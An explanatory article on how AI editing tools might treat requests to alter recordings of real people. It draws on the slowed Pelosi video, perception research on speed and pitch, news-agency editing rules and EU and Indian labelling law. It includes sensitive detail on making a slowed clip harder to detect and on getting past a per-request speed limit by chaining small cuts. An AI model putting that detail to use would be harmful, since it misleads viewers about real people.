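# How AI editing tools should handle requests to alter recordings of real people: satire, evidence tampering and harmless editing

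## What kinds of edit do people ask for, and why is it hard to tell them apart?

A recording of a real person is a photograph, audio file or video that viewers take to show what that person said or did. Editors have long altered such recordings to fit them into a broadcast, to clean up the sound, to get a laugh and sometimes to deceive. Much of this used to take some skill with editing software, but now anyone can type an edit request, meaning an instruction to an AI tool to change an existing recording. The tool's developer has to decide in advance which requests the tool should carry out, which it should decline, and which it should carry out only with a label or some other change. This is harder because many requests describe the edit without saying what it is for.

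In the data available, most requests are mundane. *REALEDIT* (Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 57,000 requests from two Reddit forums where people post photos for others to edit. Compared with the artificial requests in earlier research datasets, these were more often to remove something (a stranger in the background, a shadow across a face) or to fix bad light or blur. People were the main subject in about 55 percent of a sample of 500 images. The dataset probably underrepresents jokes because it excludes a large forum devoted to humorous edits.

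*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues at Google, 2026) sorted 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini's image tools. The features it counted include erasing people, swapping backgrounds, restoring damaged pictures, absurd humour and imitating a public figure's style. Both collections concern still images, so neither shows how often people ask a tool to slow a video or change the pitch of a voice.

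### The operations and the labels

A handful of basic operations, alone or combined, account for most edits to recordings of people:

- Changing speed plays the recording faster or slower than the event itself. Slowing stretches every word and every pause.
- Shifting pitch makes a voice higher or lower. Simple slowing also deepens a voice, so an editor who wants the result to sound like the same person shifts the pitch back up.
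- Cutting removes material, whether a cough or the half of a sentence that began with "if".
- Splicing joins material from different moments or different recordings.
- Reordering keeps the material and changes its sequence, so that an answer can end up behind a different question.
- Recaptioning leaves picture and sound alone and changes the words around them, such as the title, the date or the subtitles.
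- Regenerating uses AI to produce a new face or voice in place of the recorded one, so that the person appears to say or do something new.

Fact-checkers have their own names for the misleading uses of these operations. The Washington Post's guide to manipulated video has three categories, which First Draft's *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video* gives as missing context, deceptive editing and malicious transformation. These include narrower labels such as "isolation", which VideoNuze describes as sharing a brief clip in a way that creates a false narrative, and "omission", which it describes as cutting out large portions and presenting the rest as complete. The guide is more useful for classifying a video already judged misleading than for deciding whether to make an edit. For example, "doctoring", as PolitiFact quotes the guide, includes cropping, changing speed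 and dubbing audio, all of which are also routine in wedding videos.

People also commonly sort fakes by technique, into deepfakes and cheapfakes. A deepfake is realistic media, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake is a misleading recording made by ordinary editing, such as slowing, cutting or false captioning. Paris and Donovan coined the second term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to make the point that successful deception has never needed advanced technology. Their examples include lookalikes and old footage relabelled as new. If a user asks an AI system to run an ordinary slow-down filter and the result misleads people, it is a cheapfake even though AI did the editing.

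The kind of request matters more for a tool. A harmless edit doesn't change what a reasonable viewer would conclude about the person or event. Satire criticises through humour or exaggeration, and parody does so by imitating its target. Evidence tampering means altering, destroying or fabricating a record with intent to affect an investigation or legal proceeding. Harmlessness depends on what viewers will conclude, satire on what the work does, and tampering on what the person intends, so the editing operation alone doesn't show which kind of request it is. A lot of deceptive editing also fits none of these definitions, because it is neither satirical nor meant to affect an investigation or legal proceeding.

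### The slowed video of Nancy Pelosi

On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at the Center for American Progress's Ideas Conference. President Donald Trump had walked out of a meeting with her about infrastructure that morning. Pelosi called the encounter "very, very, very strange" and said Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations amounted to a cover-up. Journalists from the Associated Press (2019) who monitored the event said she appeared coherent throughout.

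The same day, a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of the conversation, in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words. Harwell (2019) reported in *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* that someone had slowed the footage to about 75 percent of its original speed and appeared to have changed the pitch so that the voice still resembled hers. It was unclear who had edited the video.

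The pitch correction is a good inference from the sound. In *Manipulated Video Targeting Pelosi Goes Viral*, Maura Shea, who teaches film and video at Penn State, told FactCheck.org that she could hear a "tin can" or swirling noise when Pelosi was not talking, which can happen when software slows a clip and holds the pitch steady. *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (Valverde, 2019) cites experts who pointed to stretched audio and duplicate frames, but cautioned that deliberate manipulation is harder to prove because poor streaming or encoding can change how a video sounds.

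Reports disagree about how much the editor slowed the video. Harwell wrote that it ran at 75 percent of normal speed, a reduction of one quarter. The Associated Press said the editor had slowed it *by* 75 percent, which would mean a reduction of three quarters. Nichols (2019), in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’*, quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, also using "by".

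The altered clip's running time shows that it was slowed to 75 percent of its original speed, not by 75 percent. FactCheck.org timed it at 3 minutes 7 seconds, more than 40 seconds longer than the same passage on the public-affairs channel C-SPAN. A passage of 2 minutes 20 seconds would last almost exactly 3 minutes 7 seconds at three-quarter speed, but more than nine minutes at quarter speed. A tool that receives the instruction "slow this by 75 percent" has some reason to check what the user means.

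By Friday morning, two days after the speech, the Politics WatchDog copy had more than 2.3 million views and 46,000 shares, by Harwell's count. Nichols put it at 2.8 million views by the following Monday. The page had posted the clip under a neutral line quoting Pelosi on the infrastructure meeting, and it later wrote that it had never claimed she was drunk. Commenters immediately said she was, and Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* found a YouTube copy whose description called her drunk and babbling. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, shared the video on Twitter with a remark about her "bizarre" speech pattern, then deleted the post. The next day he wrote of a "caricature exaggerating her already halting speech pattern", apparently meaning the same file that had circulated as real footage.

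Trump posted a different video that Thursday, and people often confuse the two. It was a television montage that cut a 21-minute press conference down to about 30 seconds of Pelosi's stumbles. Pelosi's deputy chief of staff called it doctored too, but Valverde compared it with other footage and found that nobody had altered her voice, so only the cutting made it unfair.

The platforms reacted in three ways. YouTube took the slowed video down after Axios asked its parent company, Google, for comment, and said it broke the site's policies. Twitter declined to comment and left at least one copy up. Its media policy banned content such as gratuitous gore but did not mention deceptively altered video (Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson, 2019, *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come*). Facebook kept the video online but cut its distribution, put fact-checks beside it and alerted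 people who had shared it. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of product policy, defended this on CNN, saying that people should make "their own informed choice about what to believe" and that the company would not remove the video because it did not incite violence (BuzzFeed News, *Facebook Says It Won't Take Down A Doctored Video Of Nancy Pelosi*).

Facebook was also slow. Axios' *Doctored Pelosi video shows Facebook's challenge ahead of 2020* (2019) cites a delay of 32 hours and attributes it to the outside fact-checkers, who needed time to inspect the video. But a month later, in remarks quoted by Fox News, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had rated the video within an hour of seeing it. He said the company's own systems had taken more than a day to flag it, which he called an "execution mistake".

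Mark Zuckerberg did not think leaving up the fake Nancy Pelosi video was a mistake, though he thought there was a good case for treating deepfakes differently. Pressman (2019), in *Why Mark Zuckerberg’s Not Apologizing For That Fake Nancy Pelosi Video*, objected that such a rule would take down a fake made with AI but leave up an equally misleading one made with old techniques. The objection seems right to the extent that the harm comes from what viewers believe, which in this case had nothing to do with AI.

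Still, a rule against the video would be hard to write. In a challenge reprinted by Nieman Lab, David Kaye, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, asked Facebook's critics to write one that would prohibit this video but protect satire, political speech, dissent and humour. Farid's answer, in the interview with Nichols, was that satire would have been fine and that this was not satire, because people were using it to smear a politician. Many people would agree, but his test depends on how people used the video, which can't be determined from the file itself.

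### One request in four settings

Suppose a user uploads a clip of a politician answering a question and writes, "slow this clip to three-quarter speed and keep the voice natural". That is roughly how the Pelosi video was made. Four users could submit the same clip with the same request and get back the same file.

The first user teaches English and wants students to catch every word. Slower speech is a standard aid, and keeping the pitch natural stops the speaker from sounding unnaturally deep. In *The Effects of Time Expansion on English as a Second Language Individuals*, Novak, Bunn and Kenyon (2019) let learners set their own playback speed and found that they preferred slower speech, but found no evidence that they understood more. This hardly matters for how a tool should handle the request, because the class knows the teacher has slowed the clip and nobody comes away with a false belief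 about the politician.

A comedy writer wants the politician to sound drunk. The late-night host Jimmy Kimmel did this to Trump by slowing down his remarks about drug-sniffing dogs (Weber, *Stephen Colbert, Jimmy Kimmel, and Jimmy Fallon laugh over Trump's 'crazy' dog musings*). In 2016 the writer Rob Beschizza posted a half-speed version under the title "Trump slowed 50%", and Language Log's *Slowed speech* did the same to Bernie Sanders, Hillary Clinton and Ted Cruz. The false impression is deliberate, but the audience can tell from the studio, the host or the title that the recording was altered. Anyone can remove that protection by cutting the ten funny seconds out of the show and posting them without the host.

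Someone running a political account wants viewers to believe the same ten seconds are genuine. This technique is now common. O'Rourke (2022), in *Video of Joe Biden slowed down his speech*, examined a ten-minute version of a speech that had lasted about eight minutes, a milder slowing than Pelosi's. In 2024, a slowed clip of Kamala Harris, overlaid with text calling her "hammered", was shared almost 75,000 times on TikTok, according to Full Fact's *Video of Kamala Harris talking has been slowed down*. Viewers have no sign that the recording was altered, and the caption shapes how they interpret what they hear.

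The last user is preparing a court exhibit, and the request could be honest or deceptive. A lawyer might slow a muffled exchange so that jurors can follow it, tell the court so, and submit the original alongside. Slow motion can help explain events, as it does in replays of soccer tackles, an example the fact-checking specialist Alexios Mantzarlis gave in comments on the Pelosi case collected by Nieman Lab. But a party to the case might instead submit the slowed file as the original to make an opponent seem intoxicated on the night in question, which is evidence tampering if done with intent to sway the proceeding.

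These cases differ in purpose, audience and presentation, none of which is contained in the clip. Presentation is also the most likely of the three to change after the tool has finished. If someone posted the teacher's file without explanation, it would serve the political account's purpose.

### Who judges, and when

An AI tool is the first to judge an edit, before the edited file exists, and it has the least information. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), which tests how image editors handle unsafe requests, defines the input as an image and a written instruction, and many tools receive nothing else. People sometimes volunteer more. One Reddit user quoted by Sushko and colleagues explained that the photo came from a grandmother's wake and would be a birthday present for the user's mother. To build their dataset, the researchers had a language model reduce such posts to the editing task.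 This one became an instruction to restore damage and enhance clarity, which left out the wake and the birthday, the details that showed what the picture was for. Even with whole conversations, Tucker-Ray and colleagues had to discard some that held too little information to place in a broad category of use.

A platform judges a file after someone posts it, when it can also consider the caption, the account's history, the audience and its comments, and often an original to compare. But waiting until then delays any action, and Farid told Nichols that removing a video after millions have watched it is "hardly helpful". A court judges even later, usually after somebody alleges harm. It can hear witnesses, examine the original recording, and press the person who made the edit to explain it much more forcefully than a tool or a platform can.

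A strict tool could stop a deceptive edit before anyone sees it, but refusing may prevent little. Farid said of the Pelosi edit that "anybody can do this", and free software was enough in 2019. A refusal would delay a determined deceiver by a few minutes, while the English teacher might give up.

The other reason is that the available tests are poor. Mantzarlis argued that any takedown rule for videos like the Pelosi one would have to rest on the publisher's intent or the audience's reaction. He thought intent was unreliable because the page had posted the video with neutral language, and that reaction was easy to manipulate because a crowd can flood a comment section. A tool deciding whether to make the edit has no audience reaction to consider yet, so it has to judge intent, mainly from what the user chose to type. The teacher may not think to mention that the edit is for a class, and someone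 planning a smear can easily claim that it is.

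## What do changes of speed, pitch and context do to an audience?

A tool has to judge an edit before anyone sees the result, but psychologists have tested some of the same edits on viewers and listeners. Most of their experiments concern slow motion in violent or sporting footage, or the pitch of unfamiliar voices. Few resemble the Pelosi video, in which someone slowed a speaker but kept her voice natural, so predictions about that edit's effect have to rely on related experiments.

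### The arithmetic of speed and pitch

Playing a recording at r times normal speed divides its duration by r and multiplies every frequency by r. The pitch shifts by 12·log2(r) semitones, where a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next and twelve semitones double the frequency. At r = 0.75, a 60-second clip lasts 80 seconds, a voice at 200 hertz (vibrations per second) drops to 150, and speech slows from 160 words a minute to 120.

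| Speed factor r | Length of a 60-second clip | Pitch of a 200 Hz voice | Shift in semitones | Rate of a speaker at 160 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 s | 100 Hz | −12.0 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 80 s | 150 Hz | −5.0 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 66.7 s | 180 Hz | −1.8 | 144 |
| 1.1 | 54.5 s | 220 Hz | +1.7 | 176 |
| 1.25 | 48 s | 250 Hz | +3.9 | 200 |

Time-stretching changes a recording's duration without changing its pitch. One common method, WSOLA (waveform similarity overlap-add), copies short overlapping slices of the recording, each a few hundredths of a second long. To slow speech down, the software spaces the slices further apart than in the original, so some of the sound occurs twice. Before placing each slice, it searches a small range of the original recording for the point where the waveform best matches the previous slice, so that the vibrations line up, and then fades one slice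 into the other. Each slice keeps its original frequencies, so the voice stays at the same pitch.

A uniformly stretched voice differs from the voice of a person who talks slowly. *Implicit learning and individual differences in speech recognition* explains that the WSOLA algorithm speeds up speech by shortening every segment by the same proportion, whereas people in a hurry also run sounds together and drop some. Slowing a recording presumably has the same limitation, since the software stretches consonants and hesitations as much as vowels. That might be part of why stretched speech can sound slurred, though this is a guess.

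When someone slows a recording, the most audible clue is the lowered pitch, because a familiar voice sounds wrong at once when it is five semitones too low. Pitch correction removes that clue and leaves subtler ones. At three-quarter speed, a video that plays 30 frames a second needs 40 frames for every 30 that the camera recorded, so the software has to repeat some or create new ones in between. The sound may also have the hollow noise that one expert heard in the Pelosi clip.

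Smaller changes can pass unnoticed. Skoog Waller, Eriksson and Sörqvist (2015), in *Can you hear my age?*, report that in a preliminary study, untrained listeners found some voices "strange" when the speech rate was changed by 20 percent, but none did at 10 percent. People also misjudge the speed of video. Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, describe earlier work in which people's estimates of a video's normal speed were off by up to 12 percent.

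### Slow motion and perceived intent

Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse published the best-known experiments on slow motion in 2016. They showed people surveillance footage of a robbery that ended in a fatal shooting, either at regular speed or in slow motion. Viewers rated how much time the gunman had to assess the situation before firing, from 0 (almost none) to 100 (quite a lot). The average rating was 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*, and slow-motion viewers were also more likely to think the gunman meant to kill.

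The researchers used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve people. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries were unanimous for conviction at regular speed and 150 in slow motion. This is nearly a fourfold increase, but the effect on a single viewer is much smaller. If each juror decides independently and votes to convict with probability p, a jury is unanimous for conviction with probability p¹². The results then imply that p is about 0.76 at regular speed and 0.85 in slow motion. So slow motion would persuade roughly nine more viewers in every hundred to convict, which is a moderate shift in opinion but a large one for a murder trial.

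The same team found a similar effect with a prohibited helmet-to-helmet tackle from American football. People who watched the tackle in slow motion thought the player was trying harder to hit the other helmet and had more chance to avoid it, according to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*. The experiment used a single clip, and the participants had no refereeing experience.

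Caruso's explanation is that slow motion gives a false impression that the person had more time to think. This is plausible because viewers can misjudge how much a clip has been slowed. The real duration of an action is the length of the clip multiplied by the playback speed, r, so a 12-second clip at quarter speed shows 3 seconds of action. A viewer who takes it for half speed will infer 6 seconds, and may well conclude that a person with that long to act did so on purpose.

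A mistaken sense of time probably isn't the whole explanation. When Caruso's team told people how much time had really passed, the effect shrank but survived. Showing them both speeds also helped only in part. *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2022) tested the explanation with four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed, and one group saw videos stamped with the speed. That group gave lower ratings of intent overall and seemed to overestimate the duration less, but their ratings still rose as the video got slower. The main analysis had only 40 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the stamp.

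### Why two studies of football officials disagree

Slow motion can also affect professionals' judgments. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, tested 88 elite referees from five European countries on 60 tackles from real matches. Each referee saw half the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed, and chose between no card, a yellow card (a caution) and a red card (a sending-off). Slow motion multiplied the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5 (a log-odds increase of 0.90). But the referees agreed with an expert panel about equally often at both speeds, 61 percent of the time at normal speed and 63 percent in slow motion.

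Slow motion made decisions harsher without making them less accurate because it made referees too harsh on some tackles and corrected their leniency on others. For a typical referee and a typical tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow card, the study's model puts the chance of an excessive red card at about 6 percent at normal speed and 13 percent in slow motion. For a tackle that the panel thought deserved a red card, the chance of giving one rises from about 41 to 63 percent. However, the panel could watch both speeds, so slow motion may have influenced the panel's decisions, which were used to measure accuracy.

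Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, found no consistent bias from slow motion. They showed 60 incidents to 80 officials from English professional football and asked whether the contact was deliberate. The officials answered yes 53.8 percent of the time in slow motion and 56.3 percent at normal speed, a difference small enough to be chance. Slow motion did affect their decisions, making incidents that had earned a yellow card on the field look milder and those that had earned a red card look worse.

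In both studies, officials punished the worst tackles more severely in slow motion. The results differed for middling tackles, possibly because the researchers cut the clips differently. Spitz and colleagues kept the same action in both versions, so the slow clips averaged 12.3 seconds and the normal ones 3.1. Mather and Breivik made every clip last 6 seconds, which is closer to what a video referee sees. Their normal-speed clips showed 6 seconds of play, but their quarter-speed clips showed only 1.5 seconds around the moment of contact.

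Mather and Breivik therefore changed speed and context together. The extra build-up in the normal-speed version might show a player lining up an opponent, which would make the contact look more deliberate and hide any effect of slow motion. Equal clip lengths may also weaken the feeling that the player had plenty of time. This is a plausible explanation for the two studies' different results, but it is untested because neither study varied speed and clip length separately. The studies also differed in other ways, such as Mather and Breivik showing each incident twice and using a different statistical method.

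Newer evidence suggests that speed does affect ordinary viewers. In four experiments with 81 to 104 participants each, *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) found that people saw more intent the slower the video was. Three experiments used animated stick figures committing sporting fouls or attacking someone with an axe or a gun, in versions lasting from half a second to two seconds, and the fourth used real sports footage. The increase was roughly linear in three of the four experiments.

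Slow motion doesn't always make the violent person look worse. *Slow motion in films and video clips* recounts an analysis of the footage of police officers beating the motorist Rodney King, which found that slowing the video made the violence look less harmful and King look more active. The analysis covered one case and wasn't a controlled experiment.

### Slower speech

Most edit requests that resemble the Pelosi case involve a person talking, and viewers judge the speaker's age, competence or sobriety more than intent to harm. Skoog Waller and colleagues come closest to testing this kind of edit. They recorded 36 Swedish speakers reading walking directions, then used a standard feature of the free audio editor Audacity to make versions 10 percent slower and faster at the same pitch. Eighty-one students guessed each speaker's age after hearing that speaker at only one speed.

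Slower speech made speakers sound older and faster speech made them sound younger, especially those in their sixties. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.47. Speech rate accounted for 47 percent of the variation in listeners' age guesses that remained after setting aside other sources, such as differences between listeners. This figure reflects how consistent the effect was, not how much older or younger speakers sounded. In a second experiment, which used spontaneous speech, slower speech again made middle-aged and older speakers sound older, but not the youngest.

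Evidence on competence and trust is more mixed. *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter* reports that listeners thought faster readers had greater cognitive ability and liked them more. But these were different people reading at their own pace, so something other than speed could explain the ratings. The systematic review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* includes two studies of public communication, one in Japan and one with Singaporean English speakers, that linked faster speech to greater perceived trustworthiness.

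Speeding up a finished recording doesn't reliably produce the same benefit. *Balancing speed and experience* found that two groups of participants rated a speaker more favourably at normal speed than at 1.25 times normal speed, but a third group preferred the faster version. It suggests that age or familiarity with sped-up video may explain the difference. The drawback was clearer in *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing*, where participants rated the credibility of news at 7.03 out of 10 at double speed, compared with 8.74 at normal speed. They also felt they had understood much less at double speed, which could be why they trusted the news less.

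Speed can affect which words people hear. In one experiment in *Revisiting Neil Armstrong's Moon-Landing Quote*, researchers slowed the speech around the words "for a" in recorded sentences. Listeners failed to report the "a" in 40.2 percent of trials, up from 20.8 percent with unaltered speech. The contrast in speed causes this effect, so slowing a whole recording evenly shouldn't produce it. But an editor who slows only part of a sentence might make listeners miss a short word next to it, without cutting anything.

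No experiment seems to have slowed a recording of a sober speaker and asked listeners how drunk the person sounds, which is the impression that made the Pelosi video notorious. Some commenters called her drunk, so the effect can happen, but their comments aren't evidence of how many viewers agreed or how much slowing it takes. Some people also saw copies with captions that had already suggested she was drunk. The experiments on age and ability make it plausible that a slowed speaker would seem impaired, though seeming older or less sharp differs from seeming drunk.

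### Higher and lower voices

Pitch has a more consistent effect on how people judge a speaker. For *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders*, Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki (2015) recorded five men and five women saying "I urge you to vote for me this November". They made a higher and a lower version of each voice, averaging 127 and 91 hertz for the men and 224 and 181 hertz for the women. Then 803 American adults heard the pairs and chose between the two versions.

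The lower-pitched version won about 60 percent of the votes for male candidates. For female candidates, it won 67 percent among men and 76 percent among women. Between 61 and 84 percent of listeners, depending on the question, also picked it as the stronger, more competent and older speaker. The design probably exaggerates the effect pitch would have in an election, since participants had to choose between two versions of the same voice and knew nothing else about the candidates.

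Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016), in *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, had people rate voices one at a time on a seven-point scale instead of making a forced choice. The 50 listeners, 27 of them blind, heard only vowels. Voices with lowered pitch still seemed more competent and more trustworthy. Sighted listeners, for example, gave women's voices an average competence rating of 3.50 when the pitch was raised and 4.75 when it was lowered. Raising the pitch made women seem warmer but had no detectable effect on how warm men seemed.

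Slowing a recording to three-quarter speed without correcting the pitch lowers the voice by 5 semitones. That is about as large as the gap between the lower and higher versions in the voting experiment (nearly 6 semitones for men and just under 4 for women). If these findings carry over to slowed recordings, the deeper pitch should make the speaker seem more competent, while the slower speech may make them seem older or less able. Correcting the pitch would remove the flattering effect and leave the unflattering one, so an instruction to "keep the voice natural" could make a slowed clip more damaging as well as harder to detect. Nobody appears to have tested lower pitch and slower speech together, and a very deep, slow voice may simply sound ridiculous.

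### Missing context

Cutting a recording, unlike changing its speed or pitch, can alter what a person seems to have said. If a politician says "I would resign if I had taken the money" and an editor removes everything after "resign", viewers hear an offer to resign. The change in meaning is obvious, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly viewers hold on to the false impression and how often they suspect that something is missing. Controlled video tests that compare the same remark with and without the question or sentence before it are hard to find.

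The football studies offer some indirect evidence. Two groups of elite officials judged slow motion differently, which might be because they saw different amounts of build-up. Cropping the picture may matter less. Mather and Breivik showed half their officials a wide view of each incident and the other half a close view from another camera, and the choice of view had no significant effect on their judgments of contact, intent or punishment. But these were experts looking at a single collision, and a close view of a protest or an argument could leave out much more.

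When Schütz and colleagues added bystanders to their animations, the bystanders' reactions changed how video speed affected judgments of intent, but approving or hostile crowd noise made no difference. An editor who cuts out the people watching an incident may therefore change how viewers interpret it, even if the incident itself is left intact.

### Why no percentage is safe

The experiment on perceived age is the clearest evidence against a simple rule for editing tools, such as allowing any speed change under 10 percent. A change of exactly 10 percent made speakers sound older without making them sound strange, so listeners may respond to an edit they don't notice. A limit based on what people notice would therefore allow the edits they are least able to correct for.

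Most of the slow-motion experiments compared normal speed with half or quarter speed, so they couldn't locate a boundary between harmless and harmful changes even if one existed. Schütz and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relationship between speed and perceived intent, which suggests that there may be no boundary and that each further reduction in speed adds a little more perceived intent.

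The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect unless we know what the audience is judging. Slowing a cookery demonstration by half changes little that viewers care about, because they aren't judging the cook's sobriety. A much smaller change could matter when viewers are arguing about whether an elderly politician is fit for office, because people judge age partly by speech rate. Slow motion could likewise matter when the dispute is about whether someone meant to hit another person. An edit is more likely to change an impression when it alters something viewers use to judge the question in dispute, when they have little other evidence, and when nothing tells them that the recording has changed. Telling them may not be enough to prevent the effect, as the basketball experiment found.

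Percentages are even less useful for judging cuts. Removing the word "not" from a ten-minute speech takes out well under a tenth of one percent of the recording but can reverse what the speaker said.

A limit on each request, such as 10 percent, would also be easy to get around. Three successive slowdowns of 9 percent would each be allowed, but together they would leave a video at about 75 percent of its original speed (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91), the same as the Pelosi video.

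## Which edits count as harmless, and which must be disclosed?

News agencies have separated routine editing from alteration for decades, and lawmakers in the European Union and India are now trying to do the same for AI tools. The agencies mostly list what an editor may and may not do to a picture, while the legal test is whether an edit changes the recording's meaning. Neither uses a percentage threshold. The two approaches often lead to the same result, but they differ on some very common requests, such as blurring a face.

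### What news agencies allow

Associated Press photographers may crop a picture, convert it to grayscale, lighten or darken parts of it, and adjust its tone and colour. *Photo Ethics*, a page from the City University of New York's journalism school, quotes the agency's rule that tone and colour changes should be the minimum needed for clear and accurate reproduction. Photographers may also retouch dust and scratches, since these were never part of the scene. They may not add anything to a photo, take anything out of it or use software to obscure a face.

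The Associated Press' *Telling the Story* bans some edits that most people would call harmless, such as removing red-eye or digitally blurring a background. Removing red-eye from a photo of a senator wouldn't mislead any reasonable reader, so the ban is stricter than a rule against misleading people. Its advantage is that editors never have to decide which details matter, so readers don't have to trust their judgment. Some outlets are more lenient about details unrelated to the news. The Online News Association's *Photos and video* describes this leniency as a slippery slope, on which editors alter increasingly important parts of a picture until the outlet loses credibility.

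Reuters has a similar policy. According to remarks published by CBS News, the agency allows Photoshop's cloning tool, which copies one part of a picture over another, only for clearing dust. It has "zero tolerance" for using the tool to remove, move or duplicate something in the scene. Campbell (2014), in *Integrity of the Image*, found a de facto global consensus among media organisations that adding or removing content in news and documentary pictures is never acceptable, but "minor" adjustments are acceptable if they aren't "excessive". Picture editors could easily disagree about what those two words allow, such as how dark a sky may get.

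The rules for sound and video are looser. Associated Press video editors may adjust levels, make speech clearer and remove buzzing, hums, clicks, pops and "overly long pauses", provided the edit doesn't conceal or alter the content. Unlike a hum from the equipment, a pause comes from the speaker, and viewers can learn a good deal from six seconds of silence after a question about a bribe. The agency seems to recognise this, because a 2011 memo published by Poynter requires a manager's permission to shorten a news subject's pauses in audio.

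### The European Union's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act creates two duties for edited recordings. Under Article 50(2), providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) must mark their systems' output so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. Under Article 50(4), deployers (the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally) must tell the audience about a deepfake with a label that people can see or hear. If an advertising agency uses a company's AI editor to make a deepfake, the company must embed the mark and the agency must add the label.

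Article 50(2) exempts providers from marking output to the extent that their system assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects the content's meaning, style or intent.

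The Commission's examples of exempt edits include noise removal, minor cropping, red-eye removal, blurring faces, deleting backgrounds and "minor adjustments to playback speed". Its examples of edits that need a mark include replacing a face, synthesising realistic speech in a specific person's voice, changing someone's body shape, and removing a person where this changes the meaning. The exemption applies to each output separately, so if a user asks the same tool to remove a hum and then to swap a face, the provider has to mark only the second file.

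An earlier draft, as summarised by the law firm Covington, required a mark for translating a text or colouring a black-and-white image, but the final version exempts both. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists face blurring and black-and-white conversion as exempt in one place and "not exempt" in another. The Commission's own text is a better guide than published summaries, though it isn't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

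It is less clear whether Article 50(2) applies when an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using other software, slows a clip by running an ordinary filter. The European Commission treats a voice recording that an AI system alters on a person's instructions as manipulated content, which suggests that it does. But the Commission excludes output from "simple data processing" that isn't specifically AI-generated or manipulated, and a fixed slow-down filter looks a lot like that. A cautious developer would mark the file anyway, because a hidden mark barely affects the user.

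### Deepfakes and satire under Article 50(4)

The AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". It can meet this definition even if the person who made it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Deployers have to consider children, older people and others who are easier to mislead if they are a foreseeable part of the audience, but not what happens if strangers spread the file beyond the audience deployers could reasonably foresee.

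The European Commission gives the example of a radio broadcast in which AI has evened out the volume and reduced the noise. The broadcast isn't a deepfake as long as the edit doesn't change the speakers' words or "their way of speaking". Slowing a recording of a politician to three-quarter speed keeps every word but changes the way of speaking. If someone used AI to make the Pelosi video today for professional purposes and presented it as genuine, it would probably count as a deepfake.

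The duty doesn't apply to edits made with ordinary software, which is how people made such videos in 2019, or to individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity, even if they share them on social media. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, partly fills these large gaps by listing prominent marking of deceptive media among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks, whatever technology produced the media.

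Satire and art still need disclosure, but in a lighter form that doesn't spoil the work. One of the Commission's examples is an image in which AI has placed a politician in a scene that clearly mocks the politician's policies. The satire has to be evident to viewers from its style, where it appears and what its audience expects. The ordinary labelling rule applies to ambiguous material and to works that both inform and entertain.

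A clip that a late-night host has slowed down would probably qualify when shown within the programme, but it might not if someone posted it without the host. A tool therefore can't decide whether an edit qualifies just by recognising humour in the request.

### Dates and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so the marking duty now covers those systems too. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

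The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can still break the law. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show compliance another way.

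### India's exception for good-faith editing

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, India's amended rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026 and require labels on synthetic media. They cover audio and visual material created or altered "using a computer resource" so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way people would likely take as genuine. This wording is broader than the EU's because it doesn't require the use of AI, so a video slowed with free editing software seems to fall within it.

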